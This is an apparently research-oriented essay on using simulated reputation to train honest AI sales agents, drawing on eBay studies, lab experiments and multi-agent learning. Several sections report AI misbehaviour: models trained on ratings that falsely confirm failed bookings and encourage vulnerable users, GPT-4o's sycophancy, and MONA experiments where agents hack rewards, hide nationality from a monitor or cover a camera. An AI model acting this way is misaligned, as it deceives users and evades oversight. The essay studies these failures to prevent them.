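In the marketplace of Yang and colleagues, a seller's reputation recovers each round by a fixed share of the gap between its current value and the maximum of 1. If that share is 10%, a reputation that has fallen to 0.6 is back to about 0.8 after seven honest rounds. Quick recovery allows a seller to cheat, wait and cheat again. If reputation never recovers, a seller whose reputation is already ruined has little reason to stop lying.

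False accusations are harder to handle. In Yang and colleagues' model, the expected complaint rate is

*pH* + *f*(1 − *H*),

where *H* is the share of buyers whom the seller harmed, *p* is the chance that a harmed buyer complains, and *f* is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. Suppose *f* is 5%. If the penalty were half the complaint rate and recovery were 10% per round, a perfectly honest seller's reputation would settle at 0.75. The threshold in Yang and colleagues' penalty, about 7.5%, prevents this but also forgives some lies. If harmed buyers complain 25% of the time, a seller can mislead one buyer in eight before it passes the threshold.

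Yang and colleagues report that their penalty works against sellers who try to exploit this margin. But they tested prompted models, and reinforcement learning would search for the margin much more persistently. Their method of setting the threshold could also fail in training. It estimates the normal rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works only while nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If all the sellers are copies of the agent in training and start lying together, the threshold will rise as they lie more.

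Unlike those running a real marketplace, the designers of a simulation often know which claims are true, so trainers could penalise false claims directly. Yang and colleagues' simulator, for instance, contains every product's real attributes, although their penalty doesn't use them. Simulated reputation is then worth using only for conduct whose honesty the simulator can't check, or if models learn something more general from the consequences of lying than from a direct penalty.

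Trainers also need a rule for the end of the episode. Besides ending the run at a random time, they can add a final reward for the trade that the shop's reputation would still have brought in, much as the buyer of a business pays for its goodwill. In the kettle example, the customer's future trade was worth $36, so this reward would make the $30 refund worthwhile even on the last day, if she would otherwise leave. However, a customer who believed the false warranty claim would also count as loyal and add the same $36.

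All these settings are partly guesswork. Lei and colleagues checked that their simulated market reproduced known market behaviour before using it to study anything new, and a training environment would need at least that much testing.

### Ratings as the reward

Customer ratings can reward an agent for lying, although they seem to avoid most of this work because they arrive soon after the conversation and already contain a judgement of the agent. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book something for the user, such as a flight or a restaurant table, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model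 told them about the error, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

In another task, users talked about problems such as drug use or violent anger. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users vulnerable, meaning that those users would reward the model for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The model could read notes from each user's earlier conversations, and it learned to encourage the vulnerable users while giving the others sensible advice. An average rating would not reveal this, because the users it harmed rated the harmful replies highly.

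The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data could stop the false booking confirmations, but the agent then learned to talk people out of booking. It told one user interested in a film festival that reading subtitles can be tiring, and never mentioned the error. Adding ordinary safety training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the mix. The trained models often looked no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to find a few exploitable people among many who are not, but it cannot show how often real people would reward such conduct, because the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable.

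A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

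OpenAI called this an early assessment. Several changes arrived at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Long-term satisfaction would probably be a better measure than an immediate rating, since people would have had time to regret bad advice. But someone who never discovers a lie may remain satisfied for years. Ratings are also less informative when almost everyone gets top marks, a familiar problem in human marketplaces.

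### Approval in place of consequences

The idea of a judge who looks ahead has a more developed form in myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe it as a way to train agents whose long-term plans people can understand. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action according to the immediate reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA adjusts it only according to

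immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how useful the action will be later. In the shop, the overseer would score the refusal in March, and the September balance would have no effect on that message.

MONA therefore avoids both the discounting and the noise, but it also removes the mechanism that the reputation proposal relies on. Customers may still leave after a lie, but their leaving no longer affects the agent's reward for it, which depends instead on how the overseer expects customers to react.

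Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes one step now to make a later exploit possible. For example, an agent might spend months building a good reputation so that it can defraud customers later. Ordinary training reinforces that preparation when the fraud pays off. Under MONA, the preparation gets no reward from the fraud, so training encourages the preparation only if the overseer approves of it for other reasons.

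The researchers tested this in three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct tests that were so easy even a bad program could pass them. When trained with MONA, it scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

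In the second, a model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. The summary was meant to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. In the invented data, the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. The model under ordinary training learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances less favourably for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without that information, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

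The third was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to cover the camera and then pushed both into the hole. A MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. Even a fairly inaccurate overseer could produce good behaviour, although the agent then had to plan more than one step ahead to do the task well.

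These tests are limited. The two with language models used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old, and had only two steps per episode. A fourth experiment came closer to a market by having two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny. The agents did try to coordinate, for instance by using the size of an opening bid to signal how much they could pay. But they settled into competitive bidding under both methods, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion. The researchers suspect their training setup was at fault.

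The approval also must not depend on the outcome. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The agent again learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, because this led the copy to the profitable decision. Farquhar and colleagues criticise the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues for the same reason. If the evaluator sees the outcome, the agent has a reason to manipulate it.

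Keeping outcomes from the overseer limits what the agent can learn. In theory, MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's estimates are perfect. If the estimates are instead the results that a given expert would get by taking over after each action, the agent does at least as well as that expert. But it may miss good strategies whose value the overseer can't recognize. The researchers give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder at first but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this drawback, and because the risks from existing systems were still limited, they did not recommend MONA for the models of early 2025.

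David Lindner, one of the researchers, was more hopeful on the podcast AXRP. He said that people can often recognise a good research proposal they would never have thought of, so an agent trained on their approval could become considerably better than they are. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that approval would fail if an overseer correctly foresaw a good result but not the bad means that would produce it, because the overseer would then approve the first step towards it. Lindner agreed that this could happen, particularly if a prediction market supplied the approval, but thought it unlikely with an ordinary human judge.

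Filan's case does not seem so unlikely in the shop. A judge who hasn't checked whether the warranty explanation is true may still correctly forecast that a customer will accept it and keep buying. MONA offers no extra protection, because the lie takes only one message. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, and say MONA needs to be combined with other methods that help overseers recognise bad single actions.

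They also describe a compromise between MONA and ordinary training, in which rewards count for a fixed number of steps and approval covers everything after that. A shop agent could be trained on each week's actual sales and complaints, plus a judge's estimate of the shop's reputation at the end of the week. A customer who found out about a lie within days would then affect the reward directly, while the judge would have to anticipate slower damage. In the grid experiment, longer planning horizons generally improved performance but made the agent more likely to cover the camera. How long the horizon should be for a language model running a business is unknown. Lindner said in the interview that the team had not achieved the realistic demonstrations they had hoped for, and that collecting approval would be expensive.

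## What keeps human sellers honest, and which of those conditions AI agents meet

The training proposal is modeled on human commerce, so it matters how much of the honesty in human markets comes from reputation. Much of the evidence is from the auction site eBay. In its early rating system, the buyer and seller in each completed sale could give each other a 1, a 0 or a −1, with a line of comment. Beside every item, eBay showed the seller's net score, the number of people who had praised the seller minus the number who had complained.

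### What a good name was worth on eBay

At least fifteen early studies compared eBay sellers with different feedback scores, and most found that buyers paid more to the better-rated ones. But those sellers may also have written better descriptions or answered questions faster. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) removed most of this doubt with an experiment. Co-author John Swanson sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000, with a single complaint. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots and opened seven new accounts. He chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his usual name and which under a new one, and kept the service and starting prices the same.

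The established account sold 63% of its lots, and the new accounts sold 56%. Allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to nearly 19%. Some of the premium may have come from old customers who recognised Swanson's name, since they made up a larger share of bidders on his usual account than on the new ones.

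Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether the premium was large enough to keep a seller honest. Suppose a seller takes $15 for a lot and never mails it. He can sell the cards again, so he gains about $15. If he then had to trade at a newcomer's prices, he would lose $1.23 a sale, which would cancel that gain after about twelve sales. However, one complaint would only lower his score from 2,000 to 1,999, and he would probably keep most of his premium. Excellent reputations have the same weakness in Cripps and colleagues' model.

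A complaint against a new seller is much more informative. In eBay data from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 good ratings had problems with 0.7% of their next sales if their record was clean and 2.5% if it had one blemish. Yet buyers in a second experiment did not seem to care about complaints. The researchers gave three of the new accounts one or two complaints each and sold 35 more pairs of lots. The accounts with complaints sold 40% of their lots, at prices no lower than the others, which sold 46%. With so few lots, that difference could easily be chance. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score and never opened the detailed record. They also cite evidence that the percentage of complaints affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. Simulated customers who read every review would therefore train an agent for buyers more attentive than these.

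In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found that weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first complaint against a seller and shrinking by 8% after it. Later complaints arrived 25% faster and did much less damage. The study was not an experiment, so whatever caused the complaint may also have reduced sales.

Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received complaints at a higher rate just before leaving than over their whole careers. Some may have cheated once they had decided to leave, but a seller whose business was failing for another reason might also have shipped late before closing.

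### Trade with and without a record

A laboratory experiment can show what happens without ratings, which the eBay studies cannot. In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) had 144 students trade for 30 rounds, switching between the roles of buyer and seller. If the buyer did not buy, the buyer and seller each received 35 cents. If she bought and the seller shipped, each received 50 cents. If the seller kept her money without shipping, he received 70 cents and she received nothing.

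A third of the students met a different stranger in each round and knew nothing about him. Another third also met strangers, but buyers could see each seller's full and accurate shipping record. The rest kept the same partner throughout. Buyers bought 37% of the time from strangers without a record, 56% of the time from strangers with one, and 83% of the time from their regular partner. Strangers with records completed 2.8 times as many trades as strangers without them, and regular partners completed 1.8 times as many as strangers with records.

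Bolton and colleagues found that a public record worked less well than a regular partner, although standard theory predicts no difference because the buyer knows the seller's past in both cases. They explain the gap by who benefits from a purchase. A buyer who tries an untested seller produces information that mostly helps other buyers, and in the market with records she earned 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents she would have kept by not buying. Buyers who had been cheated also became warier of every seller, so honest sellers lost trade because of others' conduct. A simulated market that relies on reviews may therefore discipline an agent less than one with repeat customers.

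In both markets where sellers had a reputation to protect, trade collapsed in the last two rounds. A few sellers still shipped at the end, and sellers without records shipped 36% of the orders they received, so incentives do not explain all of the honesty. But trade without records declined steadily, and a companion paper, *Trust among Internet Traders* (2004), concludes that sellers' sense of fairness is not enough to sustain trade without feedback.

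Other experiments use the prisoner's dilemma and vary the chance of another round. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length. The prospect of further rounds made people less opportunistic, by about as much as theory predicts. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from many such experiments and found that cooperation is more likely when it can be an equilibrium.

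In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, the same two economists studied how cooperation changes as people gain experience. It fell to low levels in games where it could not be an equilibrium, but did not always increase in games where it could. If learning agents resemble people in this respect, a designer who makes the future important enough to meet repeated-game theory's conditions for cooperation should still expect some training runs to end in defection.

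### How sellers get around a bad record

Human ratings are much less accurate than the records in Bolton and colleagues' laboratory. About 95% of Airbnb listings have close to the top rating. Only about half of eBay's buyers left a rating, and they complained about 1% of sales. A buyer who complained also risked a complaint in return. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2010) found that this kind of reciprocity distorted the ratings and reduced trust, and that changing how feedback flowed through the system made it more accurate.

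Some sellers faked their records. eBay warned about frauds such as using second accounts to praise oneself or attack a rival, threatening people with bad ratings, and buying good ones. Sellers could also raise their scores more cheaply by buying items, because eBay added the ratings people earned as buyers to those they earned as sellers. In an earlier version of their study, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) argued that good sellers in particular could gain by building up a score this way before they started selling.

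A seller with a bad record could also abandon the account and open a new one. Friedman and Resnick examined this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If new names are free, buyers can't distinguish an honest newcomer from a returning cheat, so they have to treat all newcomers worse. A cheat who starts again must therefore accept lower prices or fewer sales each time, but so must honest newcomers. Swanson's new accounts seem to have faced this disadvantage for some time, since their prices did not noticeably improve as they collected their first ratings, up to 17 in one case.

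Outside the laboratory, the effect of reputation is hard to separate from the other things that keep sellers honest. eBay pursued fraud, and a cheated buyer might be able to get a refund or go to court. Some buyers used escrow services, which hold the payment until the buyer accepts the goods. Sellers who shipped what they had promised may have been protecting their ratings, avoiding a fraud investigation, or simply being honest.

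Vietnam in the mid-1980s is a better test of reputation without courts. Bolton and colleagues cite the economist John McMillan's account of how traders managed with little legal protection after the country freed its markets. People in the same line of business met daily in teahouses and bars to discuss which customers were reliable. About half of the entrepreneurs in one sample had no earlier connection with the businesses that became their long-term partners. So reputation can support much trade with little help from the law, at least where people meet face to face and can't easily return under another name.

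### Eight conditions for reputation to work

AI agents can change names very easily. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation therefore cannot govern agents built on language models. They list eight conditions they consider necessary for reputation to work. The table shows these conditions, with a rough assessment of whether a training simulation could meet each one and whether an agent still meets it once a business is using it.

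| Condition | What it requires | In a training simulation | Once the agent is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Ratings stay with whoever earned them | Yes, with one fixed account per agent | The name may stay while everything behind it changes |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts later conduct | Yes, if model and prompt stay fixed during a run | Not if the operator changes either |
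| Iteration | The same parties meet again | Yes | Depends on the job |
| Memory | The agent and its community both keep records | Yes, if the software stores them | The operator can delete or edit the agent's records |
| Observability | Others see or hear about conduct | As much as the designers choose | Often poor |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad name hurts enough to change conduct | Yes, if the weight update works | Weights normally stay fixed |
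| Costly identity | Starting again under a new name is expensive | Yes, if the software forbids new accounts | Only if the platform charges or checks |
| Social learning | Others learn from seeing someone punished | Yes, because all copies receive the update | Copies do not automatically learn from one another |

Hu and colleagues trace the failures to how such agents are built. An agent has parts such as a model, a prompt, tools and a memory, and its operator can replace any of them without changing the agent's name. Its character can change easily too. In one study they cite, assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. The agent's memory is separate from the model, and an attack they describe planted false memories with a 98% success rate. Anyone with access to an agent's files can copy it, and outsiders can closely imitate some models by sending them questions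 and training on the answers. Hu and colleagues compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose personality and memories change from one time to another.

These features allow cheating that is difficult or impossible for a human seller. An operator can earn a high rating with a careful model and then switch to a cheaper or less scrupulous one under the same name. An agent can also complete thousands of small honest deals in a few hours and then use that reputation to cheat on a large one. If the marketplace bans the account, a copy can be trading under another name within seconds.

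For these reasons, Hu and colleagues prefer constraints that apply before any harm occurs. They would tie an agent's name cryptographically to its exact configuration, so that changing its model, prompt, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. Software would check the agent's actions against its declared limits as it worked, and restrict or stop it if it broke them. They admit they have not settled how small a change should count, which is a serious difficulty because an agent's memory changes with almost every conversation. If every change reset its reputation, the agent could never build one, but if small changes didn't count, an operator could make many of them and keep the agent's reputation.

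Hu and colleagues claim that reputation can't work when agents are easy to copy, but the results they cite don't go that far. They say Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when new names are free. Elsewhere, they describe the same result as showing that no equilibrium does better than making newcomers pay dues. That is inefficient, but the market still functions. New sellers on eBay, for example, sold more than half of their postcard lots. They also cite a proof that no useful reputation score can resist fake identities if it treats all identities alike. But a platform can treat identities differently by demanding a deposit from each new agent. Hu and colleagues concede that a large enough deposit could make fake identities unprofitable, though they would call that economic regulation.

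### Whether the agent has to feel the loss

Sensitivity to sanctions is the condition that would most undermine the training proposal, if Hu and colleagues are right about it. They argue that an agent must experience a bad reputation as harmful, citing brain studies in which social exclusion activated a region also involved in physical pain. A language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so in their view it cannot learn lasting lessons from punishment. They dismiss retraining as a technical process that operators carry out, rather than moral growth in the agent.

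That distinction matters for whether an agent can deserve punishment. But the training proposal only requires conduct to change, and a weight update can change conduct whether or not the model feels anything. The model Hu and colleagues rely on for theoretical support, by Nowak and Sigmund, also suggests that feelings aren't necessary. Its players have none and keep the same rule all their lives, yet cooperation spreads through selection for higher payoffs, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works.

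Hu and colleagues also imagine an agent with a record of its punishment in its context. They say it may express regret and promise to reform, but it loses the lesson when the context is cleared. Yang and colleagues' sellers fabricated less while a warning stayed in context, which suggests that such a record can work for as long as the model can read it. Making the effect last would require training, and that is a credit assignment problem that a capacity for suffering would not solve.

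A simulation can also supply the fixed identities that the open internet lacks. Hu and colleagues say that RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated groups of language-model agents, succeeded because the agents had stable identities and configurations and faced no attackers. They take this to confirm that reputation works when their conditions hold. Trainers can create those conditions, so the objection is weaker against training than against ratings for agents already in use.

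Copying a model may even help if training has given it a stable habit of paying refunds, because every copy would start with that habit, including copies with no reputation to lose. But if the model has learned to pay only when refusing would lose it future trade, a temporary copy would have little reason to pay.

Several problems would remain once a business started using the agent. Suppose the kettle shop's owner adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to avoid refunds wherever possible. An agent that spent its simulated years under one fixed prompt has had no practice resisting such an instruction. Trainers could vary the prompts between runs and include some that encourage cheating, but they could not anticipate everything an owner might write.

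An agent can also fail by losing its memory. It might promise a refund on Monday, lose its notes, and sincerely deny the promise on Friday. The customer can't tell this from a lie and will leave the same angry review. If trainers include such failures in the simulation, they will penalize some honest denials. If they leave them out, the agent may never learn to check its records before contradicting a customer.

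Fixed identities also have a drawback, because an agent that could never open a second account in training has not learned what to do when it can. If the simulation offers cheap new accounts, reinforcement learning may teach the agent to cheat, abandon its account and start again. Trainers could make this strategy lose money by making newcomers pay dues, as buyers in human markets do to new sellers. The agent would then have a reason to keep its old account in any market where starting again costs about as much as it did in training.

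### Rating the operator or the developer

Hu and colleagues consider the objection that companies have reputations even though they have no bodies. They reply that behind every company are people who suffer when its reputation is damaged, such as shareholders who lose money and employees who lose their jobs. Most AI agents today also have such people behind them. A platform could therefore rate the business that runs the agent and let that business choose the model and prompt.

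This makes hidden changes to the agent much less of a problem. A restaurant keeps its reviews when it hires a new cook, and if the food gets worse, the reviews eventually do too. Likewise, a shop that switched to a dishonest model would lose its own good reputation. Customers would still be harmed before its rating fell. The owner could also close the business and open another, but that is usually more trouble than copying software.

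Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works as long as someone can identify them. They expect accountability to get harder as agents hire other agents, because the person at the end of the chain may understand little of what happened and have little control over it. They also point to agents that hold their own cryptocurrency and run without any human owner. They say the internet is moving in this direction but don't estimate how quickly. One response they discuss, from the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, is a new kind of company run by AI systems and owned by people, so that every agent's actions could be traced to an owner.

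Even an owner who is easy to identify may have the wrong incentive. The kettle shop's owner profits when a customer believes the agent's lie about the warranty, so concern for his reputation would lead him to correct the agent only if customers were likely enough to find out.

A model's developer is better placed to notice rare lies than a single shop that uses the model. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which most products relied on just three model families. Suppose one such model lies to one customer in 500, and each shop that uses it has 100 conversations a month. A single shop would see about one lie every five months and might never notice a pattern. Across 10,000 shops there would be 2,000 lies a month, enough to show a clear pattern if someone collected the complaints and knew which model each shop used.

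But the developer's paying customers are the shops, and some of them may be happy with a model that talks shoppers out of refunds. The model's reputation with shopkeepers could then improve as it treated shoppers worse. Reputation would push the developer towards honest training only if shoppers' complaints affected its sales, for instance because a marketplace published the complaints about each model or refused to admit shops that used the worst models.

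## Experiments with small learning agents that start without norms

A language model is trained on many stories about cheats who lose their customers. If it pays a refund in a simulated shop, it is hard to tell whether it learned to do so in the simulation or is imitating people. Researchers can avoid this problem by using much smaller learning agents that were not trained on human text. Any cooperation must then come from the incentives, the learning rule, or something the researchers added to either.

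### Q-learning with a ready-made norm

In an early study of this kind, *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) trained ten agents by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but 10% of the time in this study it picks one at random. After each round, it moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation.

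The agents met in random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating cost 1 point and gave the partner a benefit *b*. Each agent carried a public label, 0 or 1, which its partner could see. The researchers assigned the labels by stern judging, one of the eight stable rules that Ohtsuki and Iwasa found. This rule gives an agent a 1 if it cooperates with a partner labeled 1 or defects against a partner labeled 0, and a 0 otherwise. Each episode had 200 encounters, and the discount factor was 0.99.

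With a benefit of 5, stern judging did barely better than a rule that labelled everyone 0 and so gave the agents no information. With a benefit of 10, the agents reached about 40% cooperation. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy others that are doing well, predict about 70% in the same game.

The learners failed because a label has no effect until agents respond to it. Early in training, partners behave erratically whatever label they see, so a label of 1 brings no benefit, while defecting saves a point immediately. The agents therefore learn to defect, and once they all do, a label of 1 still brings no benefit. Repeated-game theory allows for this bad equilibrium as well as the good one.

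Two changes to the experiment helped. In the first, the researchers fixed some agents to cooperate only with partners labelled 1. With a benefit of 5, two such agents out of ten were enough to lead the rest to cooperate and learn the same strategy. A rough calculation suggests why. A learner's next partner is one of the two fixed agents with probability 2/9, so a label of 1 is worth at least 5 × 2/9, or about 1.1 points, in the next encounter, slightly more than the 1 point a learner gives up by cooperating. With only one fixed agent, the label would be worth about 0.6 points.

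The second change added an "introspective" reward, which is the payoff an agent would get from playing against a copy of itself. This partly builds cooperation into the reward, because two copies that cooperate get 4 points each and two that defect get nothing. If the imagined game makes up more than 20% of the reward, cooperating earns more reward than defecting even when nobody responds to labels, at least with partners who share the agent's label. On its own, this reward raised cooperation to at most 75%, because some agents learned to cooperate with partners labelled 1 and others with partners labelled 0. When 5% of the agents in the population were also fixed, cooperation reached at least 90%.

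The agents then also had to agree on how to assign the labels. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent judged both players. Judges received no reward for accuracy and could benefit only later, if their labels helped other agents cooperate. Without help, the population again learned to defect. Even when half the agents were fixed, the learners cooperated with one another only 30% of the time. Adding the introspective reward raised this to 80%, and the agents usually settled on image scoring, which labels cooperators good and defectors bad.

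### Stable cooperation that learners may not reach

Newer work is more optimistic. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which cooperation is stable among Q-learners, so that small disturbances to their estimates die out. Under image scoring, a population that helps only partners with a good name is stable when

*dq* > *c*/*b*,

where *d* is the discount factor and *q* is the chance of knowing the partner's reputation. This is Nowak and Sigmund's condition with impatience added. When everyone's reputation is known, all eight of Ohtsuki and Iwasa's rules can support stable cooperation if *d* is greater than *c*/*b*.

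The agents in the 2021 study easily met that second condition, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a *c*/*b* of 0.2, but they still learned to defect. A designer can therefore use the condition to check whether cooperation will last once agents have learned it, but not whether they will learn it at all. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, populations that began by always defecting could reach cooperation under each of the eight rules. However, their image-scoring simulation was easier than the 2021 task because the agents always refused partners with a bad reputation and only had to learn how to treat those with a good one.

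Chance may help populations escape from defection. In a simpler game where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, agents moved from defection to cooperation sooner when each update used fewer interactions. Smaller samples give noisier estimates, and the noise sometimes makes cooperation look better long enough for both agents to try it. Trainers usually want less noise, but reducing it to make training more stable could also make it harder for agents that start out defecting to switch to cooperation.

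The same analysis shows that tit for tat is not a stable result for two Q-learners who keep meeting. If they are patient, the best response to tit for tat is to cooperate every time, so a learner has no reason to keep the habit of retaliating. Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise, which lets two players resume cooperation after both have defected. It is stable when *d* is greater than *c*/(*b* − *c*), and the simulated agents learned it reliably.

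### Learning to score one's neighbours

*Bottom-up* reputation means that agents learn how to score each other instead of receiving a scoring rule from the designer. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 400 agents occupy a square grid, and each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. The training method, LR2, gives every agent two small neural networks. One uses the agent's own reputation and those of its neighbours to choose whether to cooperate or defect. The other uses what the neighbours did and how others have scored them to give each neighbour a new score. An agent's reputation is a running average of the scores its direct neighbours give it, so there is no gossip about strangers.

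The network that chooses actions learns from the reward

payoff × [*β* + (1 − *β*) × reputation],

where reputation runs from 0 to 1 and *β* sets how much of the payoff an agent keeps whatever its reputation. Suppose that cooperation with a cooperator pays 1, defection against a cooperator pays 1.3, and *β* is 0.6. An agent that keeps defecting against four cooperators receives 5.2 points. If its reputation is 0.05, training counts this as only 3.2. A cooperator in the same position receives 4 points, which count as 3.6 if its reputation is 0.75. Cooperation now earns more reward, although defection still earns more in the game.

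The scoring network's reward is higher when an agent earns more from one neighbour than from its neighbours on average, and lower when the agent's score for that neighbour differs from the scores others give it. Earnings are compared after the neighbours have updated their behaviour, so a score is rewarded if it trains a neighbour to be more useful to the scorer. This would be like letting customers change the shop agent's training reward directly, without having to take their business elsewhere.

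Much of the cooperation depended on this added reward. In a mild dilemma, agents that only saw the learned scores cooperated 95% of the time, and agents trained on the reshaped reward always cooperated. In a harder dilemma, agents cooperated 98% of the time with the reshaped reward and never without it. Agents without reputations did not cooperate in either game.

The learned scores were also not clearly better than simple fixed rules. The table shows cooperation rates as the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises. Mutual cooperation always earns 1, and a lone cooperator loses 0.33. Simple standing, a version of the standing rule, excuses refusals to help agents with a bad reputation.

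| Payoff for defecting against a cooperator | Learned scores | Image scoring | Simple standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 82% | 80% | 52% |
| 1.33 | 55% | 53% | 47% |
| 1.35 | 33% | 28% | 42% |
| 1.37 | 15% | 11% | 37% |

Simple standing did better than learned scores in the two hardest cases, despite the paper's claim that learned scores have a general advantage, particularly in harder dilemmas. Raising *β* from 0.6 to 0.7 reduced cooperation in the easiest case from 82% to 15%. Cooperation fell to 35% when 10% of the agents learned from their payoffs alone, and disappeared when 30% did. It also almost disappeared when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four. These results suggest that a reputational reward tuned in one simulated market could fail in another with slightly different profits or a few agents from another developer.

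### Learning scores from the payoff alone

COOPER, the method of Song and colleagues, adds no reward for a good reputation. In the main experiment, ten agents are linked in a social network and meet in random pairs, 50 times per episode. Helping costs 0.3 and gives the partner 0.5. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every agent, including itself, and all scores start at 0. A round then goes as follows:

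1. Each agent reads its neighbours' scores and combines them with its own, using a small neural network.
2. It looks at its score for the current partner, and at its estimate of its own standing, and decides whether to help.
3. A second network changes its score for the partner, based on what the two did in their last two meetings.
4. Its neighbours can read the new score in the next round, so opinions spread through the network.

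The two scoring networks learn from the same payoffs as the policy and have no separate target. Because the decision depends on the scores, the training software can calculate how a small change in a score would have changed the decision. If the decision led to a higher payoff than expected, training adjusts both the policy and the scoring networks to make that decision more likely. To shorten the delay between a score and its effect, the update uses the scores from just after the latest meeting.

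In a network with a few well-connected hubs, the agents cooperated 72.6% of the time. Agents trained with a standard algorithm and no reputation modules failed to sustain cooperation, and LR2 also did worse. Song and colleagues attribute LR2's weakness to its formula, which multiplies losses as well as gains by the agent's reputation. An agent that helps a partner who gives nothing back loses 0.3, and more of that loss counts in training if the agent has a better reputation. In COOPER, removing the gossip network reduced cooperation, and removing the network that learns from direct meetings eliminated it.

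Larger populations cooperated less after the same number of training steps, with cooperation at about 40% for 30 agents and 34% for 60. The researchers suspect that gossip takes too long to spread through a larger network. Cooperation also reached only 38% when ten agents started by giving everyone the highest possible score, perhaps because scores could then only fall and so did little to distinguish good partners from bad.

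The norm that emerged could be very unlike human ideas of reputation. In a network where everyone heard everyone's gossip, an agent lowered its score for a partner after helping it and raised the score after refusing. It helped partners with scores above −0.3 and refused those below −0.6. Two agents starting at 0 would therefore both help, then both refuse, then both help again. Each would average 0.1 points a round, half of what they would earn by always cooperating.

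The paper argues that neither agent could gain by breaking this pattern, but its two-agent example considers only a single extra refusal. Each agent's scores depend only on its own past actions, so a partner that never helped would still receive help every second round and average 0.25 points. Gossip may prevent this in the full system, but the example does not show that the norm protects agents that cooperate. A designer therefore cannot assume that a stable scoring system penalises cheating, even when it has produced some cooperation.

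### A central learner that chooses the rule

A marketplace operator might want to learn the rating rule centrally and adjust it as sellers change. In a work-in-progress paper, *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) study a simple version of this problem. A central learner watches a population of 100 agents play a game in which helping gives the recipient ten times what it costs the helper. Each agent always helps, never helps, or helps only those with a good reputation, and agents tend to imitate others with higher payoffs. At each step, the learner sees a sample of interactions and chooses one of 16 rules for assigning reputations. Its reward is the population's level of cooperation.

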